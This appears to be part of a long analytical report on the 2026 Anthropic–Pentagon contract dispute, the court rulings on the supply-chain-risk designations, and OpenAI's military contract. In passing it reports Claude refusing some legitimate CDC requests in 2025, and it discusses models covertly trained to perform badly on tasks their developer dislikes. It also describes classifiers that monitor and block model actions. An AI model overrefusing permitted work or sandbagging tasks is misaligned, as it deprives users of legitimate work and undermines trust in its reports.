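Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", and Hegseth accused it of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) that Hegseth had no authority to stop contractors from using Claude in work unrelated to the military. It promised to challenge any designation in court. Courts have since reached different conclusions under the two laws.

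Negotiations continued after the formal designation. On the morning of 4 March, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." That day The Information published a leaked message in which Amodei attacked OpenAI and the Pentagon. Semafor reported that the leak infuriated the administration and encouraged it to carry out its threat. The leak may have hurt the chances of a deal, but it does not explain the designation, which Hegseth had signed the day before. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) apologised for the message's tone.

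### Why Anthropic excluded autonomous weapons

Anthropic argues that current models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, which Amodei defined in his refusal as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" when selecting and attacking targets. He did not object to such weapons in principle, writing that they "may prove critical for our national defense", and he supported the partly autonomous weapons in use in Ukraine. But he argued that today's models would endanger troops and civilians, and that the necessary safeguards did not yet exist. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable, but that the Pentagon had not accepted.

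This red line is therefore much narrower than Google's 2018 pledge, which ruled out weapons however well they worked. Better models and safeguards could remove the reason for Anthropic's red line.

A model that mistakes one truck in every thousand for a missile launcher could still be very useful to an analyst who checks each match before anyone fires. A weapon that fired on the same matches without a check would destroy some of those trucks, and thousands of copies would all make the same kind of mistake.

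Anthropic trains Claude and studies how it fails, so it has relevant expertise. In an email on 15 January, Amodei told the Pentagon that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's understanding of its models, and that the company was not second-guessing how the armed forces conduct operations.

The Pentagon has expertise too. Its directive on autonomous weapons already requires realistic testing and, for most weapons that would cross Anthropic's red line, approval by senior officials. A good test should reveal whether Claude is too unreliable. The Pentagon is also better placed to compare Claude with the alternatives, since a flawed model might still make fewer mistakes than an exhausted crew or an older weapon. But this argument depends on the Pentagon keeping its tests, and the January memo listed testing among the "blockers" that officials could waive.

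### Why Anthropic excluded mass surveillance

Anthropic argued that the law does not give enough protection against surveillance. Amodei pointed out that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI can automatically combine them into a comprehensive picture of each person's life, for a whole population. In the past, this would have taken too much labour to do to most people, even where it was legal. Amodei wrote that if any such surveillance is legal today, that is only because the law has not caught up with AI.

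Amodei considered the surveillance incompatible with democratic values. Better models would not resolve this objection, because they would make the surveillance more effective. Anthropic also raised a concern about reliability in the negotiations, warning that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, but its main objection was to surveillance that worked as intended.

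This red line conflicts with an "any lawful use" clause because it forbids something that Anthropic accepts may be legal. It is also hard to define. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that "domestic mass surveillance" is not a standard term in American law. Suppose military investigators buy location data for every phone that passed an air base in the past month, hoping to find one spy. Someone would have to decide whether the contract allowed this, since it is counterintelligence, which Anthropic supports, but also involves examining the movements of thousands of innocent Americans.

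Disagreement over surveillance may have prevented an agreement. Mowshowitz relied partly on private sources, who he acknowledged could be wrong or lying. He thought Anthropic and the Pentagon had probably found acceptable wording on weapons. He reported that late in the talks, Anthropic offered to allow work under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, as long as Claude did not have to analyse large amounts of public and third-party data on Americans. The Pentagon also made concessions but insisted on that analysis.

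Michael's "very close" email is consistent with this account, though it doesn't confirm the details. If Mowshowitz is right, the Pentagon was privately willing to accept some limits beyond the law while publicly rejecting all of them.

### The Pentagon's case

*Emil Michael, the Silicon Valley exec turned Trump official* (Lazarus, 2026) reported that Michael accused Amodei of having a "God complex" and said no private company should be able to dictate the military's options. Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people should decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives".

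Commanders need to know in advance which tools they can use. If five suppliers each add their own limits, an officer has to follow five sets of private rules as well as the law and military orders, and has to guess how each company would interpret its rules. The next supplier may also have very different values from Anthropic's and might, for instance, refuse to let its software help defend a particular ally. Voters cannot remove a chief executive the way they can remove a president who makes bad decisions about war. One can accept this argument against company-set limits and still think that Anthropic's two limits are sensible.

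Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a red line. If drones were approaching a base and the only effective defence crossed that line, a commander would not have time to call. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any other role in operations, and the proposal was meant to make its limits more flexible. But the company can grant exceptions in an emergency only by taking part in military decisions, which a fixed limit would keep it out of.

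The Pentagon also argued that it depended on a product that Anthropic could change. In a memo dated 2 March, Michael warned that the company might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. The evidence did not support this. Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and the model does not change on its own. To change Claude's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use.

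The government later made a better version of the argument, saying that Anthropic could secretly build its own moral and policy judgments into a new model before delivering it. The Pentagon could refuse the new model, but its old one would gradually become obsolete. According to Bot Mutiny, two of the three judges on an appeals court panel found this persuasive and wrote that the Pentagon cannot rely on AI systems "trapped in amber". Testing reduces the risk, but it could miss behaviour that appears only in rare situations.

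Michael applied similar reasoning to contractors in a podcast interview quoted by Semafor. He did not want Lockheed Martin to design weapons with a model that had a "policy bias" from Anthropic's culture and principles, though he did not mind Boeing using it to build commercial jets. A subtle bias in weapons design could be hard to find, but he gave no example of one.

This argument applies to every company that trains AI models. The government conceded in court that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model, and said the difference was whether it could trust the company. But a contract term does not establish that trust. Anthropic had at least told the Pentagon which uses it opposed, whereas a dishonest developer could accept "any lawful use" and still train its next model to perform badly at tasks it disliked.

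Dependence on a changing product is a better reason to test models carefully and buy from several suppliers. Michael partly agreed, saying in September that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

### Who should set the limits

Anthropic and the Pentagon agreed on more than their public statements suggested. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and may choose suppliers that share its views. Lin, who ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, also wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI vendor. The two sides disagreed about whether a company may sell a model for some lawful uses and not others, and about what the government may do to a company that insists on such limits.

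Mowshowitz proposed that only the president should tell the Pentagon what to do, that Anthropic should decide what it does with its own property, and that the Pentagon should find another supplier if it needs one that will follow every order. This works well when several suppliers offer similar products, but less well when one is far ahead, because its refusal then limits what the armed forces can do until another supplier catches up. Mowshowitz reported that in early March Claude was still the only large language model successfully deployed on classified networks.

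The Pentagon's claim that Anthropic had a veto was strongest when the Pentagon had no substitute for Claude. Yet Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors. If those vendors could do the work, Anthropic's refusal was an inconvenience, and he could have used one of them instead.

Elected officials also disagreed with each other, so the dispute was not simply between elected leaders and a company. Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate subcommittee that handles defence spending, called Anthropic's limits "commonsense policies" in the Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Ranking Member Coons statement on Pentagon–Anthropic dispute* (2026) and said that the vast majority of Americans support them.

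In the briefs listed in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), former defence secretary Leon Panetta and a group of retired senior officers supported Anthropic, as did employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute filed the only listed brief for the government. These briefs do not necessarily show support for company-made limits, because someone can oppose the designation and still think that suppliers should accept any lawful use.

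Anthropic has a better claim to limit Claude's use in weapons than its use in surveillance. Whether a model is reliable enough to choose targets is partly a technical question, and winning an election gives a president no expertise in it. An engine maker may likewise refuse to sell an engine for an aircraft it considers unsafe. The Pentagon can still take the risk with another supplier's product.

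How much privacy Americans should give up for security is a political question, and Congress has the best claim to answer it. Anthropic has no special authority to do so, and the Pentagon is not neutral, because it would carry out the surveillance and its own lawyers would usually be the first to decide whether it was lawful. Vinh Nguyen, the former National Security Agency official, wants Congress to settle what AI may lawfully do, and Amodei's complaint that the law is out of date also suggests that Congress should act.

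Until Congress acts, the choice of contract determines what happens where the law sets no rule. Anthropic's limits protect the public only as long as the government cannot get a similar model elsewhere, so people who support those limits also have good reason to want them in law.

The Pentagon has said that it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the two limits would have restricted the Pentagon little in practice, and the dispute was mainly about who had the authority to impose them. But intentions can change, and a contract, unlike a statement of intent, would have bound later officials.

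### What the pressure changed

Anthropic made its main concessions before the ultimatum, when it agreed to remove most of the remaining restrictions on military users. The clearest cause is the Pentagon's demand that Anthropic do so as a condition of the new deployment. There is no comparable evidence that a competing offer caused the concessions. If Mowshowitz's account is right, Anthropic also narrowed its limit on surveillance near the end, but it kept both red lines.

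From then on, competition between suppliers added to the pressure. Hegseth mentioned the other vendors when he delivered his ultimatum, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon on the day the deadline expired. Anthropic held its position even though a competitor stood to take the work, which suggests that conviction mattered. According to Lin, Anthropic said that giving up the limits would undermine its founding purpose. Commercial motives may also have played a part, since a reputation for keeping its promises may help Anthropic attract customers and staff.

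Amodei and Hegseth both believed that the United States was in a race with other states and had to stay ahead, but they disagreed about what this required. In his refusal, Amodei wrote of the need to use AI to defeat "autocratic adversaries", and said that Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Belief in a race therefore does not by itself explain why a developer drops a limit.

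Anthropic lost business because of the refusal. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with the company, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and civilian agencies including the Treasury and the State Department began removing Claude. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns.

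Anthropic told the court that the full sanctions could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the maximum value of the July agreement. The company had good reason to emphasise the harm, and an injunction in March limited some of it, so the figure reflects the company's fears more than its actual losses. Still, it shows that a government can put much more pressure on a company than an ordinary customer, who can only stop buying.

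The armed forces kept using Claude during the phase-out. On 5 March Amodei promised to keep providing the models at nominal cost, with support from Anthropic's engineers, so that troops would not lose important tools "in the middle of major combat operations". Mowshowitz wrote that Claude Gov was assisting the Pentagon in the war with Iran, with no known problems, though he did not describe its tasks. Amodei listed intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among Claude's military uses, but did not link them to a particular war. These sources support the claim that the Pentagon used Claude during the war, but they do not show that Claude helped select targets or carry out any particular strike.

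Some of this continued use was unavoidable, since several Pentagon systems relied on the model and replacing it would take time. But the government also sought new work with Anthropic. In April White House officials discussed collaborating on the company's new Mythos model, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was beginning to use it. Lin thought this was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. The government could reply that testing a model for cyber defence is less dangerous than depending on it in combat, but she noted that the government had offered no evidence to explain the collaboration.

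Michael told Vincent that by September about 90% of the Pentagon's classified work on Claude had moved to other models, and that he expected to finish the move by the end of the month. The work on Maven, which had become a Palantir system, had moved months earlier. Michael said Maven's users much preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster. He had reason to say the change had gone well, but if he was right, the Pentagon soon had substitutes for Claude, whose developer he had accused of dictating the Pentagon's options.

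## The courts on Anthropic's exclusion from Pentagon work

Anthropic sued the Pentagon in two courts on 9 March 2026, six days after Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk. A trial judge in California ruled for Anthropic in August, and an appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon in September. Both rulings can stand because Hegseth issued two designations under different laws. But the judges also disagreed about whether he had punished Anthropic for its opinions, which matters to any company that might refuse a contract term.

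### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth based one designation on a procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which Congress passed to protect sensitive military computer systems from attack. Companies can challenge such a designation in a federal trial court, and Anthropic chose the one in San Francisco. He based the other designation on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* that a company has 60 days to challenge an exclusion under that act and can go directly to the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit.

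| | California case | D.C. Circuit case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | The 2018 act (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Other orders under challenge | Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with it | None |
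| Result | Anthropic won most of its claims on 27 August | The Pentagon won, 2–1, on 25 September |

### Judge Lin's ruling

The *Preliminary Injunction Order* issued on 26 March by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California stopped the government from enforcing Trump's and Hegseth's orders while the California case continued. Judge Lin made her final ruling five months later.

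To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that the Constitution protected its speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary speaker, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government argued that a dispute over contract terms was not speech. Lin disagreed, because Amodei had also argued publicly about how governments should use AI, including in a long essay in January and a newspaper interview in February. The government did not dispute that its actions would deter others.

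The best evidence of motive is Michael's memo of 2 March, the only analysis behind the designation. He wrote that the risk had increased when Anthropic insisted on its terms, and again when it began "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin found that nobody at the Pentagon had recorded a supply-chain concern before the dispute became public.

The government could still have won by proving that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin found that it had not. The Pentagon had accepted the same two limits for two years, and the private negotiations had stayed respectful.

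Lin also found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to due process by giving it no notice and no chance to respond. With notice, Anthropic could have corrected Michael's mistaken belief that it might interfere with Claude during an operation. She relied partly on a D.C. Circuit decision issued nine days earlier about Hesai, a Chinese company. The appeals court held that the Pentagon had to give a company notice and a chance to reply before labelling it a "Chinese military company", unless there was a particular need for urgency.

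Lin read § 3252 as a law against covert acts, such as hiding malicious code in a product, but Anthropic had stated its limits openly. In her view, a supplier does not become a potential adversary because it "stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms".

Hegseth had also skipped required steps. He was supposed to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, but he discussed none in his letters to six committees. Pentagon rules called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic and one business day after Hegseth had publicly announced the result. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to ban contractors from all business with Anthropic.

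Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. But Lin set aside the § 3252 designation and the ban on contractors, and blocked agencies from enforcing Trump's order. She refused the government's request to delay the ruling for seven days, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

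In March Anthropic had asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the other designation until it decided the case. The court refused on 8 April. In its order, which The Volokh Conspiracy reproduces, the court accepted that Anthropic might suffer losses it could never recover, but was reluctant to force an unwanted supplier on the armed forces during a war. It weighed that concern against what it called "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

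At the May hearing, two of the three judges, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's lack of trust in Anthropic could justify the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). They formed the majority in September. Bot Mutiny quotes their conclusion that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding that the continued integration of Claude into its systems posed a risk covered by the 2018 act.

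Crucially, Katsas and Rao held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without any bad motive. On that reading, Anthropic could pose a risk under the act even while sincerely trying to make Claude behave well.

The majority also accepted the government's argument that the Pentagon would have to keep trusting Anthropic, because each new version of Claude carries the company's training choices. Lin had considered the same argument and found no evidence that the Pentagon's tests would miss a harmful change. The majority thought it was Hegseth's responsibility to weigh the risks of a new technology. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much proof a court should demand from a defence secretary.

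Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing military operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). A model trained to refuse certain requests could cause such a failure by refusing one in the middle of an operation, even if Anthropic did not switch anything off.

Something similar had happened on a small scale in 2025, when Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial model instead of Claude Gov. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency suspected malice. The incident is weak evidence that Claude would fail in combat, but it supports the narrower point that a developer's well-meant choices can interfere with legitimate government work.

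The majority rejected Anthropic's claim that the Pentagon had retaliated against its speech, and considered it reasonable for the Pentagon to act after Anthropic refused the two uses. The government had argued in California that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused privately. If so, the company's speech did not cause the designation.

Hegseth's ultimatum is good evidence for the government, because it concerned the contract term and contained no demand that Anthropic stop criticising the Pentagon. Michael's memo is evidence against the government, because he listed the company's behaviour in the press as a separate reason for concern. The government could have had both motives. Anthropic's refusal may have been enough to get it excluded in some way, and the publicity may have made the punishment harsher and more public.

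Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) describes her as reading the 2018 act narrowly because its history concerns hostile states, not a contractor that openly enforces its own terms.

The wording of the act gives each side some support. Congress attached "maliciously" only to the introduction of unwanted functions, which suggests that the other acts on the list need no malice. But judges often interpret a general phrase at the end of a list, such as "otherwise manipulate", in light of the specific items before it, and here those items include sabotage and data theft, which are things that enemies do.

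### What each ruling leaves in force

The two interpretations of the statutes are compatible, because a stubborn supplier might count as "any person" who could "manipulate" a product without being an "adversary" who could "subvert" it.

The constitutional rulings are harder to reconcile. Lin was judging a much broader punishment than the D.C. Circuit, which considered only Anthropic's exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain. Her case also covered a government-wide ban and an order that would have stopped a military contractor from using Claude even in its civilian business. But Lin found that the § 3252 designation itself violated Anthropic's free speech and due process rights, while the D.C. Circuit majority found no such violation in another designation that Hegseth made at the same time for much the same reasons.

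For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work for it, but Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's other business. For example, a defence company may use Claude to design a civilian helicopter but may not build Claude into mission-planning software for the army.

It is less clear whether an engineer may use Claude to write code for that software if Claude is not part of the finished product. Justice Department lawyers told Lin that the § 3252 designation did not forbid this, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. But Lin has since set that designation aside, and contractors cannot assume that the remaining designation does not forbid it either.

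Lin's ruling also leaves any agency free to choose another supplier for lawful reasons. Separately, NSPM-11 directs national security agencies to drop companies that show a pattern of conduct against its policies.

### Rehearing and appeals

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes its argument that the majority gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without "any evidence of hostility or bad motive". Anthropic also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required, and that the decision conflicts with Lin's ruling and with earlier decisions of the Supreme Court and the D.C. Circuit.

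The argument about notice looks strong after the Hesai decision. The majority accepted that national security was urgent enough for Hegseth to act immediately, yet the Pentagon had wanted Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months. The Pentagon could reply that it needed time to replace Claude safely and could not risk expanding its use in the meantime. That would justify a quick freeze on new work, but it does not explain why the Pentagon could not give Anthropic a few days to respond.

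The case was still open in mid-November, with no reported decision on the petition. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to rehear the case, since it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are not much to base a forecast on. Even if the court granted a rehearing, the designation might stay in force, because the court refused to suspend it in April.

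In California, the government appealed the March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states. The court paused the appeal to wait for the D.C. Circuit, and it was still open in October. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of 19 October lists no appeal of the August ruling, but the government normally has 60 days to file one, so it had about a week left at that point.

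### What the next supplier should expect

A company that turns down a contract term has always risked losing the contract. Lin and the D.C. majority agree that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers. A designation also stops the Pentagon's contractors from using the company for their military work.

Suppose a developer earns $50 million a year from the Pentagon and $1 billion from the Pentagon's contractors. If refusing a contract term costs it only the contract, it loses $50 million. If refusing also carries a one-in-ten chance of a designation that halves its business with those contractors, its expected loss doubles to $100 million. These figures are invented, but Anthropic predicted that the full sanctions would cost it at least half of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients.

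The Pentagon has a reasonable argument for controlling what its contractors use. If it distrusts a model, cancelling its own contract achieves little while the same model is still in Palantir's software. Lin replied that ordinary procurement rules can already keep a supplier out of subcontracts, normally after giving it notice. But the rule she cited has an exception for commercial off-the-shelf products, which might include some versions of Claude. Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, points out that the Pentagon chose a rarely used statute instead of winding down the relationship through ordinary procurement.

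Supporters of the designation distinguish declining to sell from keeping control after the sale. Joel Thayer, who filed a brief for the government, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he objects to a supplier of critical AI that "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". In *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, Eastman (2026) likewise welcomes the ruling because the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations.

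If officials keep to that distinction, a company that refuses before its first military sale should have less to fear than one whose models the Pentagon already uses. But stating limits early may not be enough to prevent a dispute. Anthropic's policy included its two exclusions from the beginning, and the dispute began when the Pentagon asked for new terms.

Henderson's reading would protect suppliers more, since a supplier could openly defend its limits without becoming a security risk under the 2018 act. Under the majority's reading, honesty about those limits is no defence. Anthropic's warning of "virtually unchecked power" is somewhat exaggerated, because courts can still review a designation. But that review offers little protection if a secretary needs only to distrust a supplier and describe a plausible way its product might fail.

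Accepting "any lawful use" might not protect a supplier from exclusion, because the government's case rested on its loss of trust in Anthropic, not on anything unusual about Claude. Even a supplier that has accepted every term therefore has a reason to avoid criticising the Pentagon in public.

Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies warned Lin that the government's actions would "chill" professional debate about the risks of AI. Four trade associations, including TechNet, told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. The same associations supported Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, in TechNet's *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026). These predictions come from opponents of the government's actions and do not show that any company has changed its behaviour.

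The government lost in California partly because Trump and Hegseth attacked Anthropic's politics online and Michael complained about the press. A future secretary who learned from the rulings could use the 2018 act, write only about the contract term and the model, and say nothing about the company's opinions. A company in Anthropic's position would then find retaliation much harder to prove, even if the motive were the same.

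The designation applies only to Pentagon work, but the D.C. Circuit's ruling matters for other agencies too, because the 2018 act gives their heads the same power to exclude suppliers. The homeland security secretary, for instance, could try to exclude a supplier for refusing to let its model track migrants. Challenges under the act go to the D.C. Circuit, which would apply the majority's interpretation unless the full court or the Supreme Court rejected it. Lin's opinion does not bind other judges, though it may persuade them.

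This power has practical limits. As of September, Anthropic was the only American company to have received a supply-chain-risk designation under § 3252. Expelling a supplier also disrupts the Pentagon, which needed about six months to move most of its classified work off Claude. Expulsion is easier when several developers compete with similar models, because the government loses little capability and the others can take over the expelled company's customers. A developer with a large lead is harder to punish, although its restrictions on use also give commanders more reason to worry.

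Congress could remove much of the threat by forbidding the government to designate a domestic company as a supply-chain risk for declining contract terms. A draft defence bill includes such language, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), a LessWrong report from Lin's courtroom in July. But if lawmakers added that protection only to § 3252, the Pentagon could still use the 2018 act, under which it won.

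## OpenAI and other suppliers accept the Pentagon's terms

OpenAI banned military use of its models until January 2024. In February 2026 it agreed to supply them to the Pentagon's classified networks for "all lawful purposes", on the same day Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Seven more companies had reached agreements with the Pentagon by May. OpenAI says it kept the limits Anthropic had insisted on, but the limits in the contract language it has published are narrower.

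### The end of OpenAI's military ban

OpenAI's old usage policies forbade activities with a high risk of physical harm, including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". On 10 January 2024 the company removed the reference to military use, as The Intercept (2024) reported that week, but kept the rule against developing weapons. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI no longer explicitly excludes the use of its AI systems*, a spokesman said OpenAI wanted principles that were easy to remember and apply. He would not say whether the remaining ban on harming others ruled out military use in general.

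OpenAI soon gave a more specific reason. In *OpenAI removes ban on military use of AI tools*, Robson (2024) quoted a spokesperson who said that some national security work fitted the company's mission, such as the cybersecurity tools it was developing with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The old ban would have ruled out even such defensive work. OpenAI could have made an exception for cyber defence, but it removed the general rule and left customers to work out which military uses it would still refuse.

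### What the 2026 contract allows

OpenAI negotiated the classified agreement between 25 and 27 February, according to Mowshowitz. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later called the deal "definitely rushed". The company published extracts on 28 February in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) and added two clauses on 2 March. It also listed three red lines, which are simpler and broader than the clauses meant to protect them.

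| Subject | OpenAI's red line | Published contract language |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | No use to direct autonomous weapons | No use to "independently direct" them where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Surveillance | No mass domestic surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, as consistent with existing law; since 2 March, no intentional domestic surveillance of Americans |
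| Other decisions | No high-stakes automated decisions, such as "social credit" | No taking over high-stakes decisions that existing rules reserve for a person |

The contract starts by permitting "all lawful purposes", and the other clauses make exceptions. Mowshowitz concluded from OpenAI's statements that the company was trusting the Pentagon to decide what is lawful. Altman said OpenAI would refuse unconstitutional orders whatever the Pentagon thought of them, and Mowshowitz could not see how to reconcile the two positions.

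The weapons clause applies only where some other rule already requires human control. The Pentagon's directive requires human judgment, but not a person's approval of each target. Senator Elizabeth Warren noted in a letter to Hegseth that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons in war (Warren (2026)). The clause may therefore add very little to the Pentagon's own restrictions. The contract also requires rigorous testing before anyone deploys AI in autonomous or semi-autonomous systems. This is useful because Hegseth's January memo treated testing as something officials could waive, but the requirement would have little purpose if the contract kept OpenAI's models out of autonomous weapons altogether.

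The clause on other decisions has the same weakness. It would not apply if a military office let a model decide whose security clearance to suspend and no rule required a person to approve the decision.

The original surveillance language mostly committed the Pentagon to following laws that already applied to it. It did not clearly cover the personal data that agencies can legally buy, which was Amodei's main concern. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, acknowledged that the language "left legitimate questions unanswered", according to TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people*. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Altman went back to Emil Michael to rework the contract after a public backlash.

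The clauses of 2 March are stronger. They forbid "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the US Army whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought this went beyond current law and would be an improvement if both sides acted in good faith. He imagined how an unscrupulous Pentagon lawyer might get around it. In the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which the clause cites, "surveillance" means intercepting communications, so analysing purchased data might not count. "Tracking" and "monitoring" suggest watching someone over time, so a single search might not count either.

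OpenAI also reported a promise that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use its services without a new agreement. Neither of the two clauses OpenAI quoted contains that promise.

OpenAI says the contract holds the Pentagon to surveillance and weapons rules as they stood at signing, even if those rules later change. *All Lawful Use*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that contract law does not usually work this way. The published text supports OpenAI only on the testing requirement, which it ties to the directive dated 25 January 2023. The ban on directing weapons refers to "Department policy" without a date, so it could become weaker if the update Trump ordered in June weakened the directive's requirements for human control.

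### OpenAI's defence

Besides the contract's wording, OpenAI relies on technical controls and its own staff. It runs its models only in the cloud, not on drones or other devices in the field. It keeps control of its "safety stack", which includes classifiers (smaller models that monitor a large one and can block some of its actions). OpenAI engineers with security clearances work alongside government staff, and OpenAI safety researchers help oversee the system.

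The company argues that these layers protect its red lines better than a usage policy can, and that other developers have reduced their technical safeguards and relied mainly on such policies. A classifier can block uses that a policy only forbids. Judge Lin's finding that Anthropic could neither see nor block forbidden uses of Claude gives the company's argument some support. Mowshowitz, however, says that Anthropic's arrangement included its own classifiers and engineers who could monitor requests. Lin had evidence from both sides, so her account is probably more reliable on this point.

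OpenAI also said it had asked the Pentagon to offer every developer the same terms and to try to resolve its dispute with Anthropic. OpenAI opposed Anthropic's designation. Mowshowitz believes Altman sincerely wanted to calm the conflict but weakened Anthropic's position by signing so quickly.

### The critics' reply

Critics doubt that the technical layers can enforce a limit missing from the contract. If the Pentagon may use a model for all lawful purposes, software that refuses a lawful request could breach the agreement. According to Mowshowitz, this is why Anthropic and the Pentagon argued so hard over wording. OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over its safety stack, which would answer the objection, but that right does not appear in the clauses it has published.

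The right may be in a part of the contract that the public cannot see. The Intercept (2026) complained in March that OpenAI had released only snippets, and later sued for the Pentagon's contracts with four developers. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (The Intercept, 2026) describes the more than 400 pages the outlet obtained, which include an amendment with OpenAI dated 27 February. The government blacked out the amendment's entire "System Oversight" section. OpenAI presents its engineers as a safeguard, but the amendment also provides for them to help military staff use the system, including at combatant commands.

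Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found a version of OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon that called for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said this was an early draft, that it had rejected the language and that the signed contract leaves it out. But The Intercept had requested only final documents, and a separate document that both sides signed on 6 February indicates that OpenAI accepted this version. A government lawyer confirmed that it was the signed version, then told The Intercept hours later to disregard the confirmation. It remains unclear which version the two sides signed. If OpenAI's account is right, a supplier could turn down a Pentagon demand and keep the contract.

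NSPM-11, Trump's June memorandum, restricts suppliers' power to block forbidden requests and update their classifiers. OpenAI's defence depends on its freedom to do both. Unless the Pentagon approves such changes in advance or treats them as minor, OpenAI may lose some of the discretion it says it kept.

### Two uses tested against the contract

Suppose the investigators who bought phone location data to find a spy near an air base ask an OpenAI model which of the phones also visited a particular embassy.

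The contract OpenAI first published would probably have allowed this search. Buying the data is legal, the search has a foreign intelligence purpose, and looking for one spy is not obviously "unconstrained". The contract has probably forbidden it since 2 March, because an ordinary reader would call this monitoring Americans with commercially acquired data. Carson's unscrupulous lawyer would answer that one search, aimed at nobody in particular, is neither tracking nor monitoring. Running the model in the cloud makes no difference here. A classifier might stop the search, but only if it recognised that a table of times and coordinates describes the movements of Americans.

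Suppose 50 drones send video to an OpenAI model on a classified cloud server. A commander has chosen the area and set a two-hour limit. The model classifies some objects as missile launchers and sends the drones a command to attack them, without anyone approving the individual targets.

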